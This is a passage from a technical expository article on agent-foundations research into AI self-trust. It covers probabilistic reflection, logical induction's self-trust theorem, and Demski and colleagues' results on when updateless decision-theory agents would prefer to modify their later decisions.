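In one sense, Carlson's machine does know that it is consistent. Since everything it knows is true, it knows that it does not know 0=1. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the machine cannot connect that statement with any particular program or theory.

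A machine that knows its own truthfulness cannot know its whole decision procedure if that procedure is Slepnev's program with "S proves" replaced by "I know". Suppose it did. If it knew that it wouldn't take some action, the chicken rule would make it take that action, and something it knew would be false. It could therefore know that the rule never applies and that its utilities are unique. But, as with a proof of uniqueness in S, it could then predict its own action, and the rule would apply, contradicting what it knew.

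Alexander's results for several machines match the difficulty with successors. A series of machines can exist in which each machine knows the exact code of every machine and knows that those below it in some ordering are truthful. But no such series exists if the ordering descends forever and the machines know some basic facts about computable ordinals.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that assigns probabilities may therefore be able to trust itself in ways that a proof-based agent cannot.

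In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider a function P that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about P itself. P obeys the usual laws of probability and gives the axioms of some theory probability 1. They prove that such a P can also satisfy a reflection principle. For any sentence φ and any fractions a and b:

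*If a < P(φ) < b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".*

If P assigns a sentence probability 0.7, it also assigns probability 1 to the claim that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and to the claim that it lies between 0.6999 and 0.7001. But P may assign less than probability 1 to the claim that it is exactly 0.7.

A probabilistic liar sentence shows why this gap is necessary. Let H be the sentence "P(H) is less than 0.5". If P(H) were 0.4, P would assign probability 1 to "P(H) is less than 0.5". That sentence is H, so P(H) would be 1, a contradiction. If P(H) were 0.6, P would assign probability 1 to H being false, so P(H) would be 0, also a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out every other value except 0.5. But if P also assigned probability 1 to P(H) being exactly 0.5, it would assign probability 1 to H being false, and P(H) would again be 0. P therefore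 assigns probability 1 to P(H) being within any given positive distance of 0.5, however small, but probability 0.5 to P(H) being slightly less than 0.5.

The proof that P exists uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no method for calculating P. Demski and colleagues note that an agent could not feasibly compute P.

P can assign probability 1 to the claim that a separate, proof-based agent has unique utilities if the axioms given probability 1 include the necessary consistency statement. This is the same approach as using an outside theory, with probabilities added.

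An agent that chooses by P itself uses a different kind of utility, the expected utility given an action. If the action has positive probability, this is a single number, so the problem of having two provable utilities does not arise. The reflection principle lets the agent be certain that the probability is positive. For example, suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent gives one-boxing a probability of 0.6 and two-boxing 0.4. It is then certain that both probabilities are above 0.3, and therefore that each action has exactly one expected utility.

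But the agent can then know too much about its own choice. One-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000,000 and two-boxing 1,000, and by the reflection principle the agent is certain that the first is higher. If it is also certain that it takes the action with the highest expected utility, it is certain that it will take one box. The probability of two-boxing is then 0, not 0.4, so its expected utility is undefined. With such a P, two actions can have different, well-defined expected utilities only if the agent is unsure that it will take the better one, for example because it has a small chance of acting randomly. A proof of uniqueness in S was self-defeating in a similar way.

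### Beliefs that improve over time

P's probabilities are all fixed from the start. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, describes an ordinary algorithm that revises its probabilities as it computes, although it is far too slow for practical use. These probabilities act like market prices. Each day the algorithm sets prices for shares in some sentences, and a share pays 1 if its sentence is true. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

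As Demski and colleagues explain, this replaces a stricter standard, under which nobody should be able to make a guaranteed profit from an agent's beliefs. That standard is unreasonable for an agent that has not had time to work out all the consequences of its beliefs. A logical inductor only has to avoid errors that are easy to exploit.

The self-trust theorem concerns what an inductor believes about its own later beliefs. Take a sequence of sentences, one for each day, that a program can write down efficiently. Roughly, the inductor's probability on day n for that day's sentence is at least 0.8, given that its probability for the same sentence will be above 0.8 on some later day, such as day 2n. A proof-based agent has no such general trust in its own later conclusions.

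The theorem holds only approximately. It replaces the sharp condition "above 0.8" with one that takes effect gradually over a small interval, because sentences like H can be counterexamples when the boundary is sharp. The inequality may also fail on any given day, and the theorem guarantees only that the shortfall approaches zero over time.

The theorem doesn't specify when the shortfall becomes small. An inductor could have absurd beliefs about its future self for the first million days and still satisfy the theorem. This matters for an agent that has to decide on day 500 whether to rewrite its own code, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that its beliefs about its future self will be reasonable by then.

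Two other theorems about logical inductors apply directly to uniqueness. One states that if a program can efficiently write down a sequence of provable sentences, the probability an inductor gives each day's sentence on that day approaches 1, even if the proofs are very long. If a chicken-rule agent uses a sound theory S and an inductor also works from the axioms of S, the theorem applies to the sequence whose sentence for day n is "no proof in S shorter than 2ⁿ symbols gives action 1 a utility of 42". Each of these sentences can be proved by checking all the shorter proofs, but the inductor gives them probabilities approaching 1 long before it could have done the checking.

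By the other theorem, the inductor's probability for any sentence that S can neither prove nor disprove approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1. The statement that the agent's utilities are unique is such a sentence. For any computable bound, an inductor can therefore become almost certain that no second utility has a proof below that bound, but it never becomes certain that there is no second utility at all. The theorem doesn't guarantee that its probability for uniqueness will be high. The limit could be 0.99 or 0.01, depending on how its programmer set it up.

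### Does an agent want to change its later decisions?

Demski and colleagues also study the problem of successors, but they use expected utility instead of proof. They say an agent trusts a later decision-maker if, given the chance to modify it, the agent does not prefer to do so. They study two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy, which specifies an action for every observation, while UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time. Both calculate expected utility from the agent's original beliefs, without updating on its observations.

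For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because all the decisions come from a single calculation, so the agent never has to trust one decision when making another.

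UDT 1.0 has a harder problem, because its decisions can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, red looks better, even though choosing green twice would earn more, so the agent has a good reason to modify itself.

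Their main theorem states that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action under five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification:* each self-modifying action fixes exactly one other decision, and cannot force further modifications.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness:* modifying a decision has the same expected utility as only pretending to do so, given that the decision turns out the same way anyway.
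- *Faith in Joint Argmax:* the agent considers the best combination of two actions. If it knows only that the second action will be whichever one its calculation selects for this combination, it expects at least as much utility as if it knew the action.
- *Action Coordination:* the agent is certain that choosing the other action separately has the same result as choosing it as part of the best combination.
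- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure:* the agent is certain that it will take the action with the highest expected utility, but need not know which action this is.

Unlike the proof-based agent, this agent doesn't have to predict its later actions. But Demski and colleagues admit that Faith in Joint Argmax comes close to requiring it. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, without a full account of how an agent could have them. Demski and colleagues suggest using the framework of Christiano and colleagues to provide one. In that framework, however, an agent that is certain of its decision procedure may also become certain of its action, as in Newcomb's problem above.

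Logical induction would be a more realistic basis, but it fits poorly with updateless decisions. A logical inductor's initial beliefs can be almost anything, so it makes little sense to keep acting on them. Demski and colleagues sketch extra conditions that might solve this, but they leave the theorem as a conjecture.

In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski pursues Garrabrant's idea of improving the theorems by letting different instances of the agent communicate. According to *Abram Demski*, his profile on the website of the research mentoring programme MATS, he has since prioritised agents that do update their beliefs, and asks when one logical inductor should trust another.

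*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to weaken the most demanding assumption. If the agent's expectation for the selected action is too low, its preference for self-modification can exceed zero by at most the size of that error. The paper also argues that, for an agent that learns over many rounds, the average error approaches zero under further conditions on the agent's beliefs and on how its decisions affect each other. This is again a result about averages, so the error can still be large in particular rounds.

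None of these theorems establishes that an agent's utilities are unique. They compare expected utilities given each action, so they assume each action has one. Demski and colleagues explain that supposing "I take this action" makes sense as long as the agent doesn't already know its own policy in detail. *Tiling Without Omniscience* comes closer to supplying the missing values in a version where the agent commits to trying every relevant combination of actions repeatedly. It can then learn a single average utility for each combination from experience. But the paper notes that this is impossible for an agent that acts only once, as A() does.
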